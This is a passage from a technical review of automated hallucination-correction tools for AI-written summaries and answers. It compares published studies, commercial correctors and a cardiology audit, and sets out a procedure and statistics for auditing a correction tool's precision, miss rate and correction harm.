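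The main judge is also the same model as the checker, so deleting the claims the checker flagged removes the ones this judge was most likely to flag, whether or not they were wrong. Llama's figures are probably more reliable.

Some of deletion's lead may come from making answers shorter, since it cut the average answer from 8.7 claims to 5.4. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of supported claims, independently of one another, it would fail 60% of answers with 8.7 claims and 43% of answers with 5.4, even if every claim were supported. Shortening the answers would therefore improve the result by 17 points without correcting any errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more.

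The ranking of the edits is fairly reliable, although Llama's small difference between replacing a claim with source text and rewriting it could be due to chance. The size of the improvement is uncertain, and nobody asked human readers which version they preferred.

### The results for summaries

Of the 916 answers, 578 were descriptions of structured data, which lowered the averages. The edits worked better on the 204 summaries. The main judge found 88.7% of the summaries unfaithful before repair, 40.7% after deletion, 45.6% after replacement with source text and 47.5% after rewriting. Rewriting kept 89.5% of the text, and replacement with source text kept 86.1%.

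The checker's confidence was also higher for summaries than for answers to questions. Half of the claims in summaries scored above 0.97, and 34% were sent for repair, compared with 50% of the claims in answers.

Rewriting came within seven points of deletion on summaries and kept nine-tenths of the text. The evidence is weak because it comes from one judge and 204 summaries, but it favours rewriting as the default for summaries, provided that every new claim is checked and the editor deletes those that fail.

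### Repairing a summary or writing a new one

The Leiden experiment left out regeneration. Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) compared regeneration with repair in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, using summaries that had gone out of date. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, summarise the first half of each source, then gave each system the draft and the whole source. The sources were either conversations or invented news timelines in which later reports overturn earlier ones, for example by raising a death toll from three to eight.

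The repair system scores how likely each token in the draft is to need changing, blanks out the doubtful ones and fills the gaps. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Faithfulness here is the score from the entailment classifier AlignScore, multiplied by 100.

| | Conversations: faithfulness | Conversations: text changed (%) | News: faithfulness | News: text changed (%) |
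|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 85.1 | 0 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Repaired | 87.9 | 9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Regenerated | 82.6 | 77 | 86.0 | 87 |

The draft summaries of conversations were mostly correct, and the new summaries that replaced them were slightly worse. Editing the news drafts, which were largely wrong, left many errors.

The best proportion of summaries to repair also depended on the material. For the conversations, Zou and colleagues repaired only the 25% of drafts with the highest risk scores. When they repaired every draft, faithfulness was 85.8, hardly better than with no repair. For the news timelines, repairing every draft worked best.

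AlignScore is a fallible checker, and Zou and colleagues also used it to select the news examples, so the exact figures call for some caution. A stronger summariser might have scored best on the conversations too. For an ordinary summary written from the complete source, the most relevant result is that repair raised faithfulness by only about one point on conversations and less than half a point on news.

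Li and Flanigan (2024), in *RAC*, found the same pattern with biographies. RAC splits a model's answer into atomic facts, searches for documents, corrects the facts and revises the answer to match. When Llama 2 wrote biographies from memory, 49% of its facts were right. Correcting every fact raised this to 80%. Checking first and correcting only the facts marked false raised it to 50%, because the check missed too many errors. When Llama 2 wrote from documents, 90% of its facts were right before correction. Correcting every fact lowered this to 81%, while checking first raised it to 91%.

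Summaries by current models are much closer to the second case. An editor that changes every claim will probably do more harm than good, and most of the benefit depends on a checker that leaves supported claims alone.

### Editors that use outside knowledge

Some editing tools compare a claim with search results instead of a document the user supplies. They correct false statements about the world rather than making a summary faithful to its source.

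The difference is clearest when the evidence doesn't mention a claim. RAC labels each fact true, false or not mentioned, and keeps those not mentioned. Li and Flanigan tried removing them and got worse results. Keeping them makes sense for a biography, since the search may have missed the right page. In a summary, RAC's rule would leave in claims that the source doesn't mention, which a faithful summary must not contain.

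RAC's main advantage is speed, because it searches once for the whole answer and corrects once. It took 3.9 times as long as writing the original answer, compared with 70 times for RARR, which runs a separate search for each of several questions about every sentence.

FactCorrector, from IBM Research, also searches the web, but it weighs all the evidence together. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe the steps:

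1. A language model splits the answer into single facts and fills in names where a fact has only a pronoun.
2. A search finds passages for each fact.
3. A model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each fact, and whether the passages support or contradict one another.
4. The program combines these judgments into a probability that each fact is true. Above 0.5 the fact counts as true and below 0.5 as false. At exactly 0.5, usually because no passage bears on it, it counts as unverified.
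5. An editor receives the false facts with the related evidence, and the unverified facts, which it is supposed to remove. It rewrites the answer.
6. The program scores the new answer and keeps it only if it is more accurate than the old one. It can repeat the process until the answer is good enough or stops improving.

On answers to questions from Reddit, half of which contained planted errors, accuracy rose from 78% to 97% with Llama 3.3 and from 70% to 93% with Mixtral. However, the program that measured accuracy had also identified what the editor should fix.

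FactCorrector did less well in a small human study of 30 answers, which had an average of 2.3 wrong facts and 4.4 right ones. People judged that it had fixed 67% of the wrong facts, but had kept only 61% of the right ones and lost 28% of them. In an average answer, it fixed about 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 right facts. That loss is large, though a lost fact isn't necessarily a new error, since FactCorrector may just have left it out.

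Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave the correctors 100 single claims that were all true, so the correctors should have changed nothing. Each claim came with some passages that supported it and others that contradicted it. According to an LLM judge, FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87 claims with Mixtral, 78 with IBM's Granite and 60 with Llama 3.3. RAC preserved 87, 73 and 77 with the same models, in that order. The claims were deliberately contentious, but the correctors still need supervision because they changed the meaning of between 13% and 40% of them.

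FactCorrector barely changed the accuracy of a set of history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better. Most of the other correctors made the answers worse.

### Editors that use a supplied document

*FRED* trains small models to edit financial text against documents that the user provides. To make training data, the researchers inserted six kinds of errors into correct answers to questions about company reports. These included wrong dates, wrong numbers and unverifiable statements. In one answer, they changed the due date of bonds from September 2018 to August 2008. The model learns to mark each error, name its type and restore the original wording, except that it marks unverifiable statements without replacing them.

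Finding errors and fixing them turned out to be different skills. The best small model, a version of Phi-4 trained on 36,000 examples, had an F1 of 97.5 at deciding whether a passage contained an error, against 90.3 for OpenAI's o3. When LLM judges scored the edited passages for agreement with the source, o3 came out ahead under two judges and fractionally behind under the third:

| Editor | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | o3-mini as judge | Llama Scout as judge |
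|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| o3 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.8 |

On the more general FAVA data, o3 beat the trained model by 7 to 14 points. By 2025, a prompted model could evidently repair errors well, at least planted ones. It is unclear from the scores whether o3 also rewrote text that was fine, which was GPT-4's weakness in the GenAudit tests.

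*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses a series of prompts and no training. A model plans how to check the text, carries out the plan step by step, and answers yes or no to whether the text contains an unsupported claim. If the answer is yes, the model revises the text, guided by its own reasoning. For a summary, it compares the text with the source document. For other tasks, such as answering a question, it may have only its own knowledge to check against.

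With GPT-3.5, HalluClean reduced the number of unfaithful summaries by 59.5%, compared with 14.5% when the researchers simply asked the model to find and fix errors. GPT-4o-mini graded the results and seems to have been too lenient. If half of the test summaries were unfaithful, which fits the published scores, HalluClean's detection step also caught 59.5% of them, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have accepted as faithful every summary that HalluClean revised. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o-mini catches only 30% of unfaithful summaries when asked directly. The 59.5% is therefore good evidence of how many unfaithful summaries HalluClean detected, but not of how many it corrected.

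HalluClean also flagged about 21% of the faithful summaries, on the same assumption, and sent them for revision.

### Two studies of news summaries

Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, tested how much the choice of evidence matters. They used GPT-4o-mini to run two correctors, RARR and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), on the 819 news summaries in SummEdits. In CoVe, a model writes questions about a text, answers them and revises the text accordingly. The evidence came from the model's own memory, one of three search engines, or the original article.

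RARR worked best with the original article. The table shows its results, including an LLM judge's scores out of 100. The last column is the average probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the edited summary contradicts a correct one.

| Evidence for RARR | Overall quality | Factuality | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 65 | 62 | 40 |
| Bing, short extracts | 69 | 60 | 35 |
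| Bing, full pages | 63 | 50 | 32 |
| Original article | 75 | 67 | 19 |

Full web pages did worse than search-engine snippets on quality and factuality because they brought irrelevant passages into the summaries. A user who has the source document should give it to the editor.

Even with the original article as evidence, CoVe changed about half of the text, compared with a fifth for RARR. One summary reported the arrest of Ozy Media's founder for fraud but wrongly called the start-up "triumphant" and "thriving". RARR replaced these words with "ailing" and "struggling" and changed almost nothing else in the sentence. CoVe also fixed the errors, but added that the company had shut down and its chairman had left. Its version also included a statement that there was no news of the arrest, two sentences after reporting it.

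Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts. RARR's prompt contains six worked examples of small edits, while CoVe's has none. When 25 people rated ten summaries corrected by each system, RARR averaged 6.8 out of 10 and CoVe 5.4. Adding a few examples of small edits to a prompt takes little effort and seems well worth doing.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that gives two language models the start of the original article, along with results from Wikipedia and a web search. Each model rates how strongly this evidence contradicts a claim, from 0 to 1, and the system edits the claim only if the average rating is above 0.5.

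The system rarely made an edit. In a test on 100 news summaries, 57 of them unfaithful, the average factuality score rose from 81 to 82. The 43 faithful summaries were unchanged, and the average score for the unfaithful ones rose from 67 to 69. When a different model did the editing, the system changed none of the summaries. One likely cause is that the models rate whether a claim contradicts the sources, not whether the sources support it, so an invented detail that no source mentions may be left in.

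Xie and Ni compare their factuality score of 82 with 67 for RARR using the original article. The 67 comes from the 2025 study, which used a different judge and sample. Under Xie and Ni's own judge, the unedited summaries scored 81, so the comparison doesn't show which system is better.

The human ratings are also hard to explain. Three raters scored 50 summaries before and after correction, and average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. But the system must have left almost all of the summaries unchanged. If it had changed a tenth of them, those summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each to raise the overall average that much.

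These editors differ mainly in what they check against and in how they treat a claim that the evidence doesn't mention:

| Editor | Evidence | Claim that the evidence doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden system | supplied source | deletes, replaces or rewrites it |
| *FRED* | supplied documents | marks it as unverifiable |
| HalluClean, on summaries | supplied source | leaves the decision to the model |
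| RAC | search results | keeps it |
| FactCorrector | web search | removes it |
| Xie and Ni's system | source, Wikipedia and web search | probably keeps it |

A summary that must be faithful to one document needs an editor that works from that document and doesn't keep claims missing from it. Web evidence makes more sense when the user cares whether the claims are true and is happy for the summary to go beyond its source.

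### Commercial correctors

Vectara and Microsoft both sell correctors that work from a supplied source. What follows comes mostly from the companies' own descriptions.

Vectara's corrector takes a summary and one or more source documents. According to Vectara's *Hallucination correction* page, the tool returns a corrected summary and a list of what it changed and why. The explanations should help a reviewer, and GenAudit's output has nothing like them. Vectara claims the tool makes "only the minimal changes needed" and keeps the intended meaning, but the page gives no test results for either claim.

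If the tool finds nothing wrong, it returns the summary unchanged. If it finds that the source supports none of the text, it returns an empty string, which Vectara describes as a recommendation to remove the text completely. A program that publishes corrected summaries automatically has to check for an empty string, or it will publish a blank summary.

Microsoft's corrector is an optional part of groundedness detection, a service that checks AI-written text against source documents. Microsoft announced the corrector as a preview in September 2024, saying customers had asked what they could do with a detected error besides block it. Its current documentation still labels correction a preview. Users choose a medical or general setting and specify whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. Microsoft says these choices adjust the detector's sensitivity and how it makes corrections.

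Microsoft's correction tool is meant to bring the text into line with the source documents, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. An error in a source would therefore carry over into the correction, and Microsoft does not promise that the corrected text will be true.

In the worked example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the latest product is SuperWidget v2.1 in the text and v2.2 in the source. The tool changes only the version number. This is about as easy as a correction gets, because the source contains an otherwise identical sentence with the right value.

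## Testing a correction tool on your own documents

Published scores are a poor guide to how well a correction tool will work on a particular kind of document. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and often misjudged how good a system was overall. They were also biased against text that paraphrased heavily or drew on distant parts of the source, as good summaries often do.

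The results vary just as much when people check the flags. Reviewers for *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (November 2026) agreed with 188 of 200 rejections by an automated checker, a precision of 94%. In a cardiology audit from the same month, precision was about 47%. Anyone relying on a tool therefore needs people to check a sample of its work.

### A procedure

1. Take a few hundred recent summaries of the kind the tool will have to handle. Run the tool and save every claim, flag and edit.
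2. Draw a random sample of flagged claims, say 100, and a separate random sample of accepted claims, say 300. A single sample of all claims would contain too few flags.
3. Mix the two samples, hide the tool's verdicts, and have two people judge each claim against the full source. A third person settles disagreements.
4. For each flagged claim in the sample, have them judge the edited version as well, without telling them which version is the edit.
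5. Calculate precision from the flagged claims, the miss rate (the share of accepted claims that are unsupported) from the accepted ones, and correction harm from the edits.

The researchers who rechecked benchmark labels took four minutes per judgment. At that rate, two people who each judge the same 400 claims will need about 53 hours in total, plus the time for the edits.

Here is an invented example. A tool splits 1,000 summaries into 10,000 claims and flags 400. People find that 60 of the 100 flagged claims in the sample are unsupported, and so are 3 of the 300 accepted ones. The edits to the 100 flagged claims turn out like this:

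| After the edit | Unsupported before | Supported before |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30 | 20 |
| Deleted | 20 | 14 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Precision is 60% and the miss rate is 1%. The 6 supported claims that became unsupported count as correction harm. The 14 supported claims that the tool deleted lower retention but add no errors.

A miss rate of 1% sounds excellent, but if only 1% of claims were unsupported to begin with, a checker that flagged nothing would achieve it too. Recall is more informative, and it takes both samples to estimate it. With $F$ flagged claims, $A$ accepted claims, precision $P$ and miss rate $m$,

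$$\text{recall} = \frac{PF}{PF + mA} = \frac{240}{240 + 96} \approx 71\%$$

The edits fix 200 errors in the whole batch and introduce 24, so the number of unsupported claims falls from 336 to 160.

That balance could easily be worse with a better summariser. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) defines a recovery rate $R$, the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, and a harm rate $H$, the share of right answers that it damages. Applied to claims with a base rate $b$, editing reduces the number of errors only if

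$$H < \frac{Rb}{1-b}$$

A tool with a 60% recovery rate corrects more claims than it damages only if its harm rate is below 3.2% when 5% of claims are unsupported, or below 0.6% when 1% are.

Test results can also help decide which edits to allow. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a system for financial questions that uses trial data to estimate how often each kind of edit repairs or damages an answer. The system picks the edit with the largest expected gain and leaves the draft unchanged if no edit is likely to help.

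### Judging the claims without seeing the verdicts

People should make their judgments before seeing the tool's verdicts, to avoid the anchoring that may have inflated GenAudit's scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind check of VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and compares them with web search results. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its overall agreement with the human labels was 84%, a figure that does not show this difference.

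People also make many mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators for a test set of answers based on long documents. The annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. The researchers therefore started with two annotators per sentence and added two more, then another two, if there was no clear majority.

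Overlooked errors are a particular problem in the accepted sample, where nothing draws attention to them. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) found that several annotators could agree that a summary of a short story was faithful and still miss errors that were obvious once pointed out. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written medical notes, mentions a similar result from a vendor, in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of that gap may be due to false alarms. Still, after people have judged the accepted claims, it seems worth running a different checker on them and asking for a second look at any it flags.

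### Why a tool's own checker should not grade it

The main judge in the Leiden experiment was also the checker, so it was likely to approve the edits whether or not they were right. Such a judge will probably miss any error it missed the first time, and if it wrongly flagged a correct claim, it will count the removal of that claim as a successful repair.

Using a different language model helps, but less than one might hope. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a prompted detector had an F1 of 0.929 when scored against a language model's labels, but only 0.692 against human labels. The gap was much smaller for a fine-tuned detector, which presumably made different mistakes. It scored 0.708 against the model's labels and 0.663 against human labels.

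*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured such shared mistakes in a related task, grading text against written criteria. The researchers gave three LLM judges 84 cases that a decision model had confidently gotten wrong. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their mistakes were independent. One possible explanation is that some of the human labels departed from the written criteria, in which case the models weren't always wrong.

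Grading text with the same checker that guided its writing doesn't always mislead. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) used VeriScore both to guide a writing system and to grade its output, and needed human labels to check whether this had skewed the grades. Six annotators agreed with VeriScore's verdicts at least as often on this output as on text written without VeriScore's help.

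### Inserted errors can flatter a checker

You can test a tool by inserting errors into good summaries, so that you know the right answers in advance. However, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that results on such synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, which models make during ordinary work. They also describe a middle category, semi-natural errors, which models make when researchers create conditions that make mistakes likely, such as withholding the text a model needs. These errors are genuine, but their frequency is not representative of ordinary work.

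Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a detector fine-tuned on each kind of data had an F1 of 0.996 on answers that a model had been told to get wrong, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two sets of natural errors. In a plot of the texts, the prompted errors formed a visibly separate group, which suggests that the detector could learn to recognise their style.

The effect was much smaller for a detector that relied on prompting alone. Its F1 fell from 0.825 on the inserted errors to 0.617 and 0.694 on the two natural sets, but mainly because the natural sets contained fewer bad answers, which lowers precision. Its recall was 87% on the inserted errors and 86% and 82% on the natural ones. Inserted errors are therefore most misleading for testing a tool that was trained on the same kind of error.

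Prompted models can do far worse on real errors than on inserted ones when they have to locate them exactly. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test on long image captions, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 at marking inserted errors and 0.10 at marking real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. *DetailVerifyBench* suggests that inserted errors can still show which of two models is better, and these scores fit that, since Gemini 3 Pro did better on both kinds of error.

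In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on inserted errors found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 peer reviews of scientific papers, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms along with the 20 correct flags, so roughly 7% of its flags were correct.

Inserting errors into a summary is a quick way to check that a tool works at all, for example by seeing whether it notices a changed date. Precision, recall and correction harm should be measured on real model output.

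### The cardiology audit

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, carried out nearly all of this procedure on answers to medical questions rather than summaries. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, and the system then checked it against European Society of Cardiology guidelines. A summariser works from a source text, so its errors may well differ, but the checking and editing can be audited in the same way.

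The test used 160 questions, 100 about realistic patients and 60 about facts in the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five retrieved passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the system checked the new answer, for up to three rounds of correction. Masimov and colleagues ran every question three times with each of four retrieval set-ups, for a total of 1,920 runs.

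The checker refuted 606 claims on its first pass. Many of them were repeats of the same claim in different runs, so there were only 160 distinct claims. Masimov and colleagues judged all of them by hand, and a practising physician confirmed every claim that they counted as a real error. Of the 606 flags:

- 284 were real errors, which contradicted the guidelines
- 235 were mistakes by the checker, because the claim agreed with the guidelines
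- 50 were correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict them
- 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

Precision was therefore 47% overall. For a summary, though, the last two groups would count as unsupported, because the source either doesn't contain the claim or contradicts it. By that standard, precision would have been 61%. People have to agree on what counts as unsupported before they start judging, since the definition changes precision by 14 points here.

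The set-ups differed in how finely they divided the guidelines and where they searched. Long passages included whole tables, while short ones contained a single recommendation or, for some tables, a single row. Two set-ups also searched only the guideline, or the guideline and section, that the question came from. The figures for one run are averages over the three.

| Retrieval set-up | Claims flagged | Real errors | Precision (%) | Known errors caught in one run (%) | In three runs together (%) |
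|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7 | 35.6 | 71.2 |
| Short passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 71.2 |
| Short, one guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| Short, one section | 154 | 78 | 50.6 | 41.2 | 79.7 |

With shorter passages alone, the tool caught more real errors but also raised more false alarms. Searching only the right section gave the best results on every measure, probably because it excluded passages that looked relevant but applied to different patients. The six-point range in precision could still be due to chance, given about 150 flags per set-up. The section filter also required knowing where each question came from, which a user checking a summary of a long report often won't know.

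### Repeated runs and second checkers

The 59 "known errors" in the table are distinct errors that at least one of the twelve runs of a question flagged. They exclude any error that every run missed, so recall is known only for questions that the system flagged at least once. For the same reason, the fact that all four set-ups together caught 100% of the known errors doesn't show that they caught every error.

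Three runs caught about twice as many known errors as one. Masimov and colleagues recommend repeating the check where recall matters, at less than two cents per run. But each run apparently began with a newly written answer. If the new answer didn't contain a known error, the run counted as having missed it. Repeating the check on one fixed summary may therefore raise recall by much less than the table shows.

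Evidence is mixed on how much a model's verdicts vary when the input stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), LLM judges comparing two responses reversed their verdict 13.6% of the time on average. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Splitting text into claims may vary more than judging the claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

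Repeated runs also accumulate false alarms. Of the 160 distinct claims that any run flagged, only 59 were real errors, a precision of 37%. Claims that all four set-ups flagged were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only one set-up flagged. Requiring flags from at least three set-ups gave a precision of 51% and caught 64% of the known errors. Someone who reviews every flag could combine the flags from several runs and start with the claims flagged most often. An automatic editor should act only on claims flagged several times.

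Masimov and colleagues also ran a second checker, GPT-5.4, on all 606 flagged claims, using the same prompt and passages. It rejected 234 of the 284 real errors, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had wrongly flagged. Editing only the claims that both checkers rejected would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but left 50 real errors uncorrected. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. A second checker from another company would be a better choice.

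### How a wrong flag turns a correct claim into an error

Suppose a company report gives sales growth as 10% for 2024 and 6% for 2025, and the summary correctly reports 6% for 2025. The search returns a sentence from the 2024 section, "Sales grew by 10%", which doesn't repeat the year. Then:

1. The checker compares the two numbers and rejects the claim.
2. The editor gets the claim and the reason for the rejection, with an instruction to fix it. It changes 6% to 10%.
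3. The checker looks at the new claim. If the search returns the same sentence, it accepts the claim.

The summary is now wrong, but the tool has recorded a successful correction. If the editor had changed the claim to "Sales grew in 2025", the claim would still be true but less useful.

In the cardiology audit, the checker wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines. The edits turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. Of the 59 distinct real errors, the edits fully corrected 38 and weakened 8. The edits therefore introduced one error for every two or three they fixed, even though a strong model did the rewriting.

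The final answers still contained 76 claims that the checker rejected. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. Another 26 were original errors that the system had failed to fix, and the rest were new errors and claims based on other versions of the guidelines.

Most of this damage began with a wrongly flagged claim, so a stronger editor would not have prevented it. The second checker would not have flagged 45% of the claims that the edits harmed, so requiring both checkers to agree might have avoided almost half of the damage.

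### The errors that the checker accepted

The estimate of the miss rate used a sample of 300 accepted claims. The second checker rejected 11 of them. The physician then reviewed those 11 and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either checker's results. She found 3 errors among the 11 and 2 among the 89.

Dividing 5 errors by 100 claims would give 5%, which is too high because the disputed claims made up 11% of her sample but less than 4% of the 300. Each group has to count according to its share of the 300:

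$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11} = 0.0217 + 0.0100 \approx 3.2\%$$

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%. But the method is worth copying, since it directs the reviewer's time to the claims most likely to be wrong and still gives a fair estimate for the rest. The same precaution applies to any sample that includes claims picked because they looked suspicious.

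All five errors were small deviations. For example, one answer put a threshold for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues think that a simple comparison of numbers and recommendation wording would have caught four of the five.

The system accepted 14,274 claims in total, so a miss rate of 3.2% means about 452 of them were wrong (between 95 and 963). The paper's headline result, that only 1.7% of final answers (32 of 1,920) contained a genuine error, leaves out these accepted claims and covers only the 49 errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end. If the 452 wrong claims were spread at random over the 1,920 answers, about 21% of answers would contain at least one (plausible range 5% to 39%).

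Masimov and colleagues also conclude that the system reduced errors roughly tenfold, from 284 to 32, but this compares a count of claims with a count of answers. Counted in claims, errors fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. If the 452 accepted errors were present both before and after editing, the total fell from 736 to 501, or by about a third. That estimate is rough (the interval for the miss rate allows anything from 19% to 62%), but it describes the effect of the editing more fairly.

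It also gives a better estimate of recall than the known errors do. On the first pass, the checker caught 284 of an estimated 736 errors, or 39%, with a range of 23% to 75%. The checker was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model by late 2026, so a stronger one might do better.

### How many claims to check

For a share $p$ measured on $n$ claims, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

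If 50 of 100 audited flags are right, the tool's estimated precision is 50%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Halving that margin requires auditing 400 flags. Auditing 100 flags is enough to distinguish a tool like the cardiology checker from one with 90% precision, but not to choose between two tools at 50% and 58%.

The formula is unreliable for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known results and found that its 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate:

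$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

If 90 out of 100 sampled flags are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's precision runs from 83% to 94%. In the audit of medical notes, 20 of 21 sampled findings were correct, a precision of 95%, but the smaller sample gives a wider interval, from 77% to 99%.

The usual formula doesn't work if a sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose people check 300 accepted claims and find nothing wrong. If the true miss rate were $m$, the chance of that would be $(1-m)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $m$ is about 1%, so a higher miss rate is unlikely. In general, if people find no errors in $n$ claims, the upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule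 for samples of more than 30, but also recommends considering how thoroughly people looked for problems. If the checkers notice only two-thirds of errors, the limit for 300 claims rises to 1.5%.

Recall will usually be the least certain figure. In the invented example at the start, 3 misses in 300 gave a miss rate of 1%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Recall, estimated at 71%, could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 88%, even if the precision estimate were exactly right.

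Repeated or related claims make a sample less informative than it looks. The cardiology audit covered 606 flags but only 160 distinct claims, so the margin of error on its precision estimate is probably closer to eight percentage points than to four. Taking no more than one or two claims from each summary reduces the problem.

Once people have measured the shares of bad and good summaries that a checker fails, $r$ and $f$, they can turn around the formula for Vectara's published rates to estimate the error rate of a much larger batch. If the checker fails a share $x$ of the batch, the true share of bad summaries is

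$$b = \frac{x-f}{r-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula with a confidence interval. With the earlier values of $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, a published rate of 6.5% means a true rate of 2%. If $f$ is really 0.06, the true rate is only 0.7%, so a small error in $f$ can greatly change the corrected rate when bad summaries are rare. In one of the paper's examples, an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human-labelled items, however large the batch.

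These corrections may not carry over to another summariser. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a judge makes the same mistakes on every model's output. A team that switches summarisers should therefore label a new sample.

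## Having a person review the suggested edits

GenAudit lets a person decide whether to accept each edit, and it seems to help that person find errors. In a user study by Krishna and colleagues, reviewers caught 62.2% of the wrong words in a set of summaries without GenAudit and 79.4% when they could see its edits and evidence.

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the summaries of BBC news articles. Most of the summaries would have contained no errors, so Krishna and colleagues had the same model add some. They prompted it to make changes that would be hard to notice and no longer than five or six words, such as replacing a name with another from the article.

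Twenty-three people each checked two summaries as a qualifying test, and the four with the highest F1 scores took part in the study. Those four checked 96 summaries, half of them with GenAudit's help. They had three minutes per summary, and the screen was the same in both conditions except for the tool's output. The difference in recall with and without GenAudit was statistically significant (p < 0.02).

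There were only four reviewers, and they weren't typical. They were chosen through a tryout in which one of the two summaries came with GenAudit's output, so the selection favoured people who were good at using the tool. The significance test compared two groups of summaries and therefore gives little idea of how much other reviewers would gain.

The conditions probably suited the tool as well. Reviewers had only three minutes to read an article and check its summary, and a tool that points to likely errors should help most when there is no time to read everything. The reviewers also knew they were looking for errors, some of which the researchers had planted. Someone who has just checked 50 correct summaries may read the next one less closely.

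Krishna and colleagues don't report how many correct words the reviewers marked as wrong. Reviewers can catch more errors simply by marking more text, so the tool may have increased false alarms as well as the share of errors they caught.

### What happened to the errors GenAudit missed?

The study also leaves open how well people checked the text that GenAudit hadn't marked. Suppose the tool marks a share $g$ of the errors, and reviewers accept all of those marks and find a share $u$ of the remaining errors themselves. Their recall is then

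$$g + (1-g)\,u$$

Reviewers using GenAudit found 79.4% of the errors in total, but $g$, the share that GenAudit marked, is unknown for these summaries. If GenAudit marked 40% of the errors, the reviewers must have found 66% of the rest, slightly more than they found without the tool. If it marked 55%, its recall on real errors in BBC news, they found 54% of the rest. If it marked 70%, they found only 31% of the rest, which could mean that they largely stopped reading the unmarked text, or that the errors GenAudit missed were also hard for people to find.

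### When an explanation backs a wrong answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to reviewing a summary. They had 162 members of the public check answers that a language model had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the study's location and main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had told the model to make up plausible errors. For example, one answer gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada.

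Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third of them could open the full article, another third saw only the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw only an explanation written by a language model.

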